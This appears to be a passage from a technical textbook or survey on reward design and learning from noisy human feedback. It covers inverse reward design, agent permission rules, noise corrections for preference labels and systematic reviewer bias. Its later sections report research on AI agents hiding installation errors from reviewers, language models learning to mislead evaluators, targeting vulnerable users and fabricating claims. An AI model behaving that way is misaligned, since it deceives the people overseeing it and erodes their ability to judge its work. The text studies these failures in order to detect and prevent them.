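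### Treating the written goal as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers will make mistakes, and try to build an agent that allows for them. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function includes no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through. The proposed robot treats her reward function as evidence about what she wanted in the places she had in mind. It works as follows:

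1. The robot considers many reward functions that Alice might really want, including some that penalise lava and some that do not.
2. It works out how it would behave in her training environment if it followed the reward function she wrote.
3. It calculates how good that behaviour would be under each candidate, and treats candidates that rate it highly as more probable.
4. In a new environment, it looks for a route that is acceptable even under the worst of the plausible candidates.

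The third step uses the formula

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w).

Here v is the set of weights Alice wrote, w is a candidate for the weights she really wants, and M is her training environment. P(w) is the candidate's prior probability. φ is the average amount of each terrain the robot would cross if it followed v in M, so w·φ is the score of that behaviour under the candidate. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written, so that a candidate does not become more probable merely by giving all behaviour a high score. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how good Alice is at choosing a reward function.

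There was no lava in the training environment, so the lava entry in φ is zero and the robot can't learn anything about lava from Alice's choice of weights. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that a square of lava is worth −10, 0 or +5 points, and knows that a square of dirt is worth −1. A shortcut crosses two squares of lava and two of dirt, and a detour crosses eight squares of dirt. The shortcut scores −22, −2 or +8, depending on the value of lava, and the detour always scores −8. A robot that maximised its average score would still drive through the lava, because the shortcut averages about −5.3. A robot that compares the worst cases takes the detour, because −8 is better than −22.

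Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while lava covered 5 per cent of each test map. With simple terrain labels, robots using inverse reward design entered lava in far fewer runs than robots that followed the written reward literally. They also coped with a test in which lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on another.

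In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements per square and had no label for lava. The method still worked well when the written reward used these measurements directly. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to reason from behaviour that depended on the classifier's labels instead of directly on the measurements. This made it harder to find a reward function that fitted the behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that function was. Robots that followed the written reward literally also did worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one square of lava for the target. The experiment involved no human designers, so it tests the calculation but not the assumption about how people make mistakes.

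The method's main weakness is its assumption that the designer is approximately right about the training environment, with errors that follow a simple random pattern. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for the approach, because many experts wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones. But five of their 30 participants wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, and many made the same mistake of ranking conditions one at a time. If β is high, the robot would trust these rewards too much. The robot must also know which situations the designer considered, and the true goal must be among its candidates.

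Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, which would take some of the designer's limited time.

### Permissions as design choices

People also write permissions with familiar cases in mind, just as Alice thought only of dirt and grass. Suppose the programmer at the billing company has approved the same Python test script ten times and then creates an allow-rule, which lets the agent run matching commands without asking. The programmer is thinking only of the tests, but if the rule covers every Python command, the agent can also run a script that deletes customer records.

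Many users create rules that let an agent do almost anything. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands, which can control almost anything on a computer. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules for programs such as Python that amount to nearly the same thing. Anthropic does not make clear whether the last two figures are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly half had a rule that allowed almost anything, or only of those with a rule, in which case about a quarter did.

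Many of these users probably did not intend to allow so much. In a survey of software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2 per cent said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files. But a rule that allows any Python command also allows the agent to delete files, even though the rule doesn't mention deletion. Anthropic's auto mode now suspends such broad rules so that its classifier can check the commands, but the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

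Rules about consequences, such as spending or deleting, might seem easier to get right than rules about commands. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those an AI model referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

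The group that wrote rules blocked 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 per cent for the group that approved every action and 54 per cent for the group with the AI model. Participants in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions during the task. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The difference between the rules group and the AI-model group was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully random one.

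"Ask" was a reasonable choice for spending because the category included both the airport ride the user needed and a lounge pass nobody had requested. "Never" would have blocked the ride, and "allow" would have let the agent buy the pass. A narrower rule, such as a spending limit for transport, could have separated the two, but the user would have had to think of it beforehand. Software must also recognise which actions a rule covers. In a separate test of an automatic labelling system, Yan found that a "never" rule would have missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped.

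### Checks before release

Designers can find many of these errors without training or running an agent. Knox and colleagues recommend comparing outcomes that have an obvious order, as they did with the crashed and parked cars. The billing agent's reward function is wrong if deleting the failing tests scores at least as high as honestly reporting that the agent could not find the fault.

The designer can then calculate how much risk the scores encourage. Suppose the billing agent earns 10 points for finishing a repair and none for stopping to ask, and loses 90 points if it corrupts customer records. If q is the chance of corruption, continuing without asking scores an average of 10 × (1 − q) − 90 × q, which is positive whenever q is below 10 per cent. A company that considers a risk of nearly 10 per cent to its records unacceptable needs different scores.

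Knox and colleagues also advise looking for outcomes that the reward function leaves out or counts twice. For example, separate penalties for collisions and repair costs both count damage to the car. They recommend writing out the full specification, including when a run ends, because this can expose problems. Only one of the ten papers they studied closely included a full specification.

Testing should include situations that the designer did not choose. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for environments likely to expose a faulty reward. In simulated tests, the method improved rewards more than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. In one revealing case, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. Booth and colleagues' results suggest also testing the goal with a model or learning algorithm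 other than the one used to tune it.

A designer can also ask the people affected to rank several behaviours, then compare their ranking with the reward function's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well the two rankings agree, but warns that the measure can mislead if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they really believe.

To check permissions, the designer can remove them one at a time and see whether the agent can still do its job. *Aletheia* (2026) automates this for rules files. It flagged all 314 malicious files in its test and three of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 US cents per rule. The malicious files contained deliberate attacks, so the result does not show how well the method finds permissions that are too broad by accident. The method could also flag a permission that the agent needs only in rare cases, if the test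 tasks do not include those cases.

The last check is to attempt a forbidden action in a test copy and confirm that the software blocks it. GitHub's coding agent, for example, can save changes to its own branch of a project, but GitHub blocks it from pushing them directly to the main branch. At the billing company, a tester could tell the agent to change the live customer database and confirm that the database rejects the connection.

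## Learning from feedback that contains random mistakes

Some of the comparisons that a developer uses to train a reward model will be wrong. If the errors are random, the developer can usually still learn what the reviewers want, but this takes more comparisons and some idea of how often the reviewers make mistakes. Overestimating the reviewers' reliability tends to do the most damage.

### The noisy-choice model

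Suppose a reviewer at the company compares two repairs of the billing code, A and B. Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores that the repairs deserve, given what she really wants. The standard model of her answer is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))].

The rationality coefficient, β, works the same way here as in inverse reward design. A reviewer with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better repair. For a given β, how often a reviewer picks the better repair depends only on the gap between the two repairs' scores. The table below shows these frequencies.

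| Gap between the scores | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 55% | 62% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 82% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

Most mistakes therefore fall on pairs that are nearly equal, where a mistake costs little.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the noisy-choice formula from a version of satisficing. It assumes that a person's choices fall short of the best available score by some average amount, and otherwise assumes as little as possible about how the person chooses. A larger average shortfall gives a lower β. This version of satisficing is looser than Simon's, in which a person takes the first acceptable option. The formula also covers choices among many options, such as all the ways a person could have demonstrated a task, if its denominator has a term for each option.

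β has no meaning without a scale for the scores. Doubling every score and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't distinguish a careful reviewer with weak preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Researchers have often avoided the question by setting β to 1 or to some other convenient value.

### Why it is dangerous to overestimate β

The assumed value of β determines how far each answer shifts a system's beliefs. Suppose a system considers it equally likely that A is better than B by one point and that B is better than A by one point. The reviewer prefers A but clicks on B by mistake. Her answer multiplies the odds in favour of B by exp(β), which is 1.6 if the system assumes β is 0.5 and 148 if it assumes β is 5.

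A single correct answer would cancel the mistake in either case, so the danger is greatest when there are few answers. If the reviewer's true β is 0.5, she picks the worse repair 38 per cent of the time, and there is about a 28 per cent chance that most of her answers to five such questions will be wrong. After three wrong answers and two right ones, a system that assumes β = 0.5 still gives the correct hypothesis a 38 per cent chance, while one that assumes β = 5 gives it less than 1 per cent and has little reason to ask again.

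### Estimating β from questions with known answers

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it helps to measure the rationality level β instead of assuming it. They first give a person a known reward function, such as a list of points for stepping on tiles of different colours, and ask them to give feedback as if they wanted to maximise those points. They then choose the β that makes the person's answers most probable. Their simulations used five queries for each of four known reward functions, followed by five queries about an unknown one.

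If every pair has a gap of one point, a reviewer who picks the better option in 15 of 20 comparisons has an estimated β of ln(15/5), or 1.1. But 20 answers leave a lot of uncertainty. The usual 95 per cent interval for her accuracy runs from about 56 to 94 per cent, which corresponds to a β between 0.2 and 2.7.

The simulations used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles and 1,000 candidate reward functions. The system learned from comparisons, demonstrations or stops, where a person halts a run at a chosen point. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret, which is 0 if the learned reward function leads to behaviour as good as the true one does, and 1 if the behaviour is no better than random. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default value of 1, and did about as well as the true β. Setting β too low did little harm to the behaviour, although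 it made the estimated scores less accurate.

Three propositions in the paper help explain why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it:

1. If a person never makes a mistake, the true reward function fits the answers best whatever β the system assumes.
2. The higher the assumed β, the more confident the system becomes in a small set of reward functions.
3. If a person makes a mistake, the probability that the system assigns to that answer under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. It is at most exp(−β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the best option and the chosen one.

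The first proposition seems too strong. A reward function that exaggerates the gap between A and B makes a correct choice of A even more probable than the true reward function does, and the proof leaves out the denominator that would show this. A weaker claim does hold for comparisons: at any β above zero, a correct answer is more probable under reward functions that rank the pair correctly than under those that rank it wrongly. That is enough to support Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err towards a low β when a good estimate isn't available. The advice doesn't extend to β = 0, because a system that assumes this value learns nothing from any answer.

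Fitting β can also help when people's mistakes do not follow the noisy-choice model. In one test, simulated people gave too little weight to later rewards and too much to intense moments. Learning from their demonstrations led to a regret of 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. With the fitted β, the system treats a biased person as a noisy one and so relies on that person less. Fitting β did not help with people who were too optimistic about what would happen next. For them, the best β varied widely between reward functions, so a value fitted on one did not transfer well to another.

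Seven people took part in the user study. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. Participants steered a dot with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and the dot kept sliding if they did not press a key in time. They had unlimited time for the comparisons and could see how long each run had spent on each colour. The researchers tested each reward function using a β fitted on the other four, which gave 35 trials.

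Using the fitted β instead of the default of 1 significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the system also used the fitted values to choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001). Five trials from one person are not independent, so these p-values may overstate the evidence. The study also relied on people adopting an artificial goal, which is easy with coloured tiles but harder with something like the quality of a code change. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that such calibration may be difficult in some settings.

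### Correcting for flipped labels

A reviewer can also mix up left and right, or click without reading. These mistakes are as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one. Researchers often model them with a flip rate, ε, which is the same for every pair and is the chance that the recorded answer, or label, is the reverse of the correct one.

Training a reward model means minimising its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the labels. For a single comparison, the loss is −log P(label), where P comes from the noisy-choice formula. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace it with

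corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded label) − ε × L(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the correct label. Suppose ε is 25 per cent, so the corrected loss is 1.5 × L(recorded) − 0.5 × L(reversed). Let a be the loss for the correct label and b the loss for its reverse. Three times in four, the recorded label is correct and the corrected loss is 1.5a − 0.5b. Otherwise it is 1.5b − 0.5a. The average is

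0.75 × (1.5a − 0.5b) + 0.25 × (1.5b − 0.5a) = a.

The correction removes the bias, but the labels still carry less information. Under simplifying assumptions, Chowdhury and colleagues show that training with a flip rate of ε needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without flips. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10 per cent, four times at 25 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent. At 50 per cent the labels contain no information, so collecting more of them does not help.

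Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons directly. DPO gives each response a score of

c × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model),

and puts these scores into the noisy-choice formula. The constant c controls how far the model can move from the original. Papers usually call it β as well, but it does not measure the reviewers' reliability. The corrected loss works with these scores too, and Chowdhury and colleagues call this version robust DPO.

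An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, which gives (1 − ε) × L(recorded) + ε × L(reversed). If ε is 25 per cent, training stops pushing the two responses apart once the model gives the recorded label a 75 per cent probability. This limits overconfidence but does not recover the loss on the correct labels. Robust DPO pushes the responses apart harder in every pair, including pairs with flipped labels, and relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones.

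Chowdhury and colleagues tested both methods by training a language model to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to label 10,000 pairs correctly, then flipped each label with a probability of 40 per cent. The table shows the average positivity of the resulting reviews, where 1 is the maximum.

| Training method | Clean labels | Flipped, no correction | Flipped, conservative | Flipped, robust |
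|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

This was a favourable test for robust DPO, because the researchers flipped the labels themselves and kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment.

The researchers also used a set of real human comparisons of chatbot answers, collected by Anthropic, whose flip rate was unknown. They tried values from 10 to 40 per cent, and 10 per cent worked best. With the larger of two models, robust DPO improved the win rate against human-preferred answers by 51.2 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent for ordinary DPO and 39.2 per cent for conservative DPO. This is encouraging, but language models judged the wins. The researchers also used part of the test data to choose the flip rate that suited robust DPO, then applied the same rate to conservative DPO.

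A constant flip rate is unrealistic if reviewers make more mistakes on long or confusing answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate rate for each pair of responses, based on their length, how improbable they are under the language model, and how far apart their current scores are. When the estimated rate is 50 per cent, training ignores the pair, and above that it can treat the label as reversed. Reversing labels could correct obvious slips, but it could also overrule a reviewer who noticed something the model has not yet learned.

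### Combining answers from several reviewers

Majority voting can reduce random errors in feedback before training. If three independent reviewers are each right 75 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 84 per cent of the time. With five such reviewers, it is right 90 per cent of the time.

Having several reviewers vote on each pair isn't always the best use of their time. A vote of three lowers the flip rate from 25 to 16 per cent, and by the formula above, training then needs about 2.1 times as many pairs as it would with perfect labels. Since each pair takes three answers, that is about 6.3 answers for every pair needed with perfect labels. Asking one reviewer about each pair and correcting the loss takes only four. If new pairs are easy to produce and the flip rate is known, it is better to collect single answers on more pairs. Repeated answers become more valuable when the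 developer does not know how reliable each reviewer is.

A simple majority vote gives a careless reviewer the same influence as a careful one. Suppose one reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time, two others are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right only 79 per cent of the time, so the developer would do better to follow the first reviewer alone. If she chooses A and the other two choose B, her choice gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, while theirs together give odds of 2.25 to 1 (1.5 × 1.5) for B, so the combined odds still favour A by 4 to 1.

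Usually nobody knows these accuracies in advance. The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates them together with the correct answers. It works as follows:

1. Start with a provisional answer to each comparison, for example the majority vote.
2. For each reviewer, work out how often she gives each possible label when the provisional answer is A, B or a tie. The resulting table is called her confusion matrix.
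3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each comparison.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

The third step uses the formula

P(t | labels) ∝ P(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …,

where t is a possible correct answer, P(t) is how common that answer is overall, and C₁(t, y₁) is the chance that the first reviewer gives the label y₁ when the correct answer is t. The matrix contains more information than a single accuracy score. It can reveal, for instance, that a reviewer tends to call a tie when one option is clearly better.

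In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use this method to prepare labels for DPO. They point out that ordinary training treats a 3 to 2 vote the same as a 5 to 0 vote. Their version gives more weight to pairs on which reliable reviewers agree, although an evenly split pair still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. They report better results than standard methods achieve on the same data.

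They also claim that the method does not unfairly penalise a reviewer who receives many difficult comparisons. It offers partial protection at best, because the confusion matrix has no term for difficulty. If the company sends its hardest billing changes to its most experienced reviewer, colleagues who see the same changes may disagree with her often, and her estimated reliability will fall. The method also assumes that reviewers err independently, so it will treat people who share a mistake as reliable.

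*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting reviewers by their own consistency rather than their agreement with colleagues. Reviewers would get less weight if their answers changed when they were asked again later, with different wording, or with the options in a different order. They would not lose weight for holding an unusual view, but someone who always prefers the longer answer would still get full weight.

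### Tests with simulated reviewers

Collecting new human answers for every version of an algorithm would be slow and expensive. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) therefore provides a benchmark with simulated teachers, which are programs that compare short clips of a robot's behaviour and are programmed to make mistakes. One teacher chooses according to the noisy-choice formula, one is short-sighted, one flips the correct label at a fixed rate, one skips some questions, and one calls a tie when the true scores are close. The researchers know the true reward function, so they can measure exactly how much each fault harms the robot's performance.

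Researchers still use these teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapted them to rate single clips. The mistake and skip rates were both 10 per cent in a mild condition, and 20 and 25 per cent respectively in a harsher one.

Uniform random errors do not seem especially harmful if there are enough labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 84.3 to 75.7 per cent when the researchers replaced half its training labels with random ones. A random label is right about half the time, so this is equivalent to a flip rate of about 25 per cent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the noisy-choice model, and 33.6 per cent of them differed from the correct answer. The trend its theory predicts still appeared, though slightly less cleanly, and the paper suggests more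 comparisons would help the errors average out. But Xu and colleagues cite a study in which raising the flip rate by 10 per cent could cut a language model's win rate by 30 per cent.

Errors are harder to deal with when they depend on what the reviewer is looking at. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated teachers who made more mistakes when two runs looked alike, when the robot's joint forces differed greatly, or when the reward model's prediction of the better run was uncertain. They trained simulated walking and running robots with 10 to 40 per cent of the labels wrong. They mainly tested RIME, a 2024 method designed to filter out wrong labels.

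Methods of this kind treat a label as suspect if the reward model predicts it poorly. This works when the flipped labels are on obvious pairs, but less well when they are on close pairs, where even correct labels are hard to predict. In some of these conditions RIME did much worse than with uniform errors, and in most of them it did worse than methods with no filter. On one walking robot, though, results were better with errors linked to joint forces than with uniform ones. One of the simulated teachers was also unrealistically bad, because it gave the wrong answer on every pair below a certain level of confidence, whereas a person who can't tell two runs apart would be right about half the time.

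The common corrections all assume that errors follow a known pattern. Fitting β assumes that mistakes become rarer as the gap in scores grows, while a constant flip rate assumes that the gap makes no difference. The Dawid–Skene method assumes that each reviewer has their own stable error rates. If real mistakes follow a different pattern, a correction can produce a worse reward function than no correction at all.

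### What happens with real human labels

Human labels can be much worse than the simulated ones. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked two sets of human comparisons of a simulated robotic hand handling a pen, and found that 60 per cent of the labels in one and 55 per cent in the other contradicted the task's true reward function, making both sets less accurate than random guessing. The flip corrections above that use a single flip rate can't handle this, because they require that rate to be below 50 per cent.

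The paper treats the contradictions as noise and attributes its method's weak results on this task to them. It supports this with a test that added artificial errors to the labels for a four-legged robot, in which every preference-based method performed worse as the error rate approached 50 per cent. But random mistakes alone should not push the error rate in a large set of labels past 50 per cent. The reviewers may have been judging something else, such as how natural the movement looked. If so, the labels could be good evidence of what the reviewers wanted, despite being poor evidence of the official score.

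Discarding uncertain labels sometimes helps. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) had a small language model relabel Anthropic's human comparisons, then trained a larger model on the 30 per cent of labels the small model was most confident about. In one pair of models, the larger model scored 71.3 per cent, against 61.8 per cent when trained on all the human labels. In another pair, the scores were 67.7 and 64.4 per cent.

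Most of the gain in the first pair came from the selection, since using all of the small model's labels gave only 63.2 per cent. The pairs a model is confident about are probably easier, and the comparison does not show how well human labels for the same pairs would have done. Gold reward accuracy, the measure used, also relies on a reference reward model rather than new human judgements. For an agent whose rare mistakes are serious, discarding the difficult cases could remove the examples it most needs to learn from.

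### Estimating the flip rate in practice

A company can get a rough idea of its own flip rate by giving some comparisons to two reviewers. If each errs independently with probability ε, they agree with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε².

Agreement of 82 per cent therefore suggests a flip rate of 10 per cent, and 62.5 per cent suggests 25 per cent. The company can also check which cases reviewers disagree on. If the disagreements cluster on close pairs, the noisy-choice model fits better than a constant flip rate. If they cluster on long trajectories or on one person's work, the company needs a separate rate for each kind of case or each reviewer.

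Shared mistakes make this estimate too low. Planted comparisons with known answers avoid the problem.

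## Finding the errors that more feedback does not remove

A company can reduce random mistakes by collecting more answers, but more answers only make a systematic error look better established. Suppose a good repair of the billing code deserves 4 points and a faulty one deserves 2, but the faulty one comes with a confident report, and reviewers unconsciously add 3 points for that. If r is the score a repair deserves and b is the reviewers' shared bias, the noisy-choice formula becomes

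P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × [r(A) + b(A)]) / (exp(β × [r(A) + b(A)]) + exp(β × [r(B) + b(B)])).

With β = 1, a single reviewer picks the faulty repair 73 per cent of the time. A majority of three picks it 82 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always does. The reward model learns r + b, and the comparisons alone can't separate r from b. Training then makes the problem worse, because the agent shifts towards whatever scores highest, including confident reports that were rare in the original data.

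Casper and colleagues divide the problems of human feedback into tractable ones, which better methods could address within reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and fundamental ones, which would need a different approach. They admit that the two categories are not sharply separated. They class the problem of reviewers seeing only part of the work as tractable, but the problems of people being misled and of tasks too hard for people to judge as fundamental.

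The choice of reviewers can also create shared errors. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI described selecting reviewers partly because they agreed with its researchers, who may have their own blind spots.

One way to look for systematic error is to remove the least consistent reviewers and see whether the mean rating changes. If their mistakes were random, it should stay roughly the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that this filtering shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some verdicts would have changed because fewer people were voting, but that does not easily explain the shift in mean ratings. The test can't show that the remaining reviewers are right, because they may share a different bias.

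### When reviewers see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training favours when a reviewer sees only part of a run. In its main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package for running calculations on a graphics card. The reviewer sees only a log. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that discards error messages. If a normal installation fails, the log shows an error. If the installation fails with errors discarded, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had skipped it.

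Suppose a working installation is worth 10 points, skipping it is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −6 because the user does not know that anything is wrong. If half of all attempts fail, installing normally is worth 3 points on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 2.

The reviewer sees something different. When the log is silent, she thinks there is a probability h that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it skipped the installation. She therefore values a silent log at −6h, and hiding errors appears to be worth

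0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6h) = 5 − 3h.

This is more than 3 whenever h is below two-thirds. For example, a reviewer who suspects a hidden failure behind one in three silent logs would still give an average of 4 points to the agent that hides errors and 3 to the honest one.

More comparisons do not help, because they only make the estimate of these apparent scores more precise. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, standard training favours whatever gets the highest value of

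apparent score = Σ P(run | what the reviewer saw) × true score of the run,

where the sum covers every run the reviewer thinks possible. The proof assumes that the same run always produces the same log and that the reviewer follows the noisy-choice model. It also applies to direct preference optimisation.

Lang and colleagues call the hidden error messages a case of deceptive inflation, in which the agent scores better by making reviewers overestimate its work. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to stop reviewers underestimating its work. Their second example involves installing NumPy, a Python library, which normally produces no message when it succeeds. If the reviewer suspects that the agent skipped the installation when no message appears, training favours a long log that the user does not want. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can therefore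 replace hidden failures with padded reports. The researchers prove that the agent must show at least one of these behaviours if training on apparent scores leads to a strategy that is not truly the best, and the truly best strategy does not look the best.

A company can look for this problem by having a second group of reviewers, with full access to the machine, check a random sample of finished runs. If the first group approved 90 of 100 installations and the second finds that only 75 work, the difference measures how much the log misleads reviewers. The company should repeat the test during training, because a growing gap suggests that the agent is learning to exploit the first group's limited view. Other signs are an increase in commands that discard errors, and logs that get longer while the success rate does not rise.

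The direct remedy is to give reviewers more evidence. For an installation, this could be the result of a test program that runs on the graphics card, recorded by software that the agent cannot alter. Lang and colleagues also raise the option of combining a few labour-intensive judgements based on full information with many easier ones based on partial information. The judgements based on full information require a reliable record of what happened and people with time to study it. More information may still not be enough for difficult work. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

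### Modelling what the reviewer believed

If full information is impractical to provide, a developer can try to correct for what reviewers believed. When a reviewer approves a log that shows no errors because she thinks nothing went wrong, the system should learn that she likes runs without errors, not runs that hide them.

Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated reviewers whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four small cases where standard training chose the wrong strategy, training that accounted for the reviewers' beliefs found the best strategy in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors, so the reviewer's choices don't show how she would value success with errors discarded separately from success without. A reward function that gives a very high score to success with errors discarded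 fits her choices perfectly. The researchers' theory predicted a similar ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and they attributed that success to luck.

When the answers contain enough information to identify the goal, small mistakes about the reviewer's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned scores. But the developer must know, for every log the reviewer might see, how likely the reviewer thinks each possible run is. Nobody has this information for a real coding agent, and people do not form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state.

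*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents a person's belief as a list of features and how strongly the person thinks each is present. If reviewers approved of a robotic hand that blocked their view and only seemed to grasp an object, the system would attribute their approval to grasping rather than to blocking the view. This is more practical than modelling beliefs about whole runs, but the work is theoretical, and a developer would still have to identify the features that matter and find out how reviewers perceive them.

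### When training rewards persuasion

A reviewer who has all the evidence can still be persuaded to misread it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. The study used two small language models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems.

For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. They saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the judgements from before and after RLHF with known correct answers. They trained the reading model with two reward models, one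 based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

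Approval rose although the models barely became more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. Lack of effort does not seem to explain the poor judgements, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to write. One of its programs passed every test the reviewer tried but only 26.8 per cent of the full tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program.

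Wen and colleagues' figures are no longer a reliable estimate of how much ordinary training misleads people. In a December 2025 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They describe their counter-evidence as partial, so it does not show that RLHF never makes models more misleading.

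The programming reward was also crude. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) about as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), but a program can pass two easy tests and still be wrong.

### What other studies have found

Chandna and colleagues also stress that feedback from paid reviewers differs from feedback from users. Most of the evidence on users comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them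 while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This could easily be missed in an average over all users. A company should therefore check outcomes separately for groups that may be more vulnerable, such as beginners who cannot read the code they approve.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that the share of responses with a perfect rating rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80 per cent. But in a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

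*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded language models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, one model's average effect on beliefs rose from 0.37 to 0.86. On test cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The experiment shows how quickly models can learn to fabricate when nothing in the reward penalises it, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary reviewer feedback has the same effect, because it rewarded persuasion directly.

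### How a small preference for agreement grows

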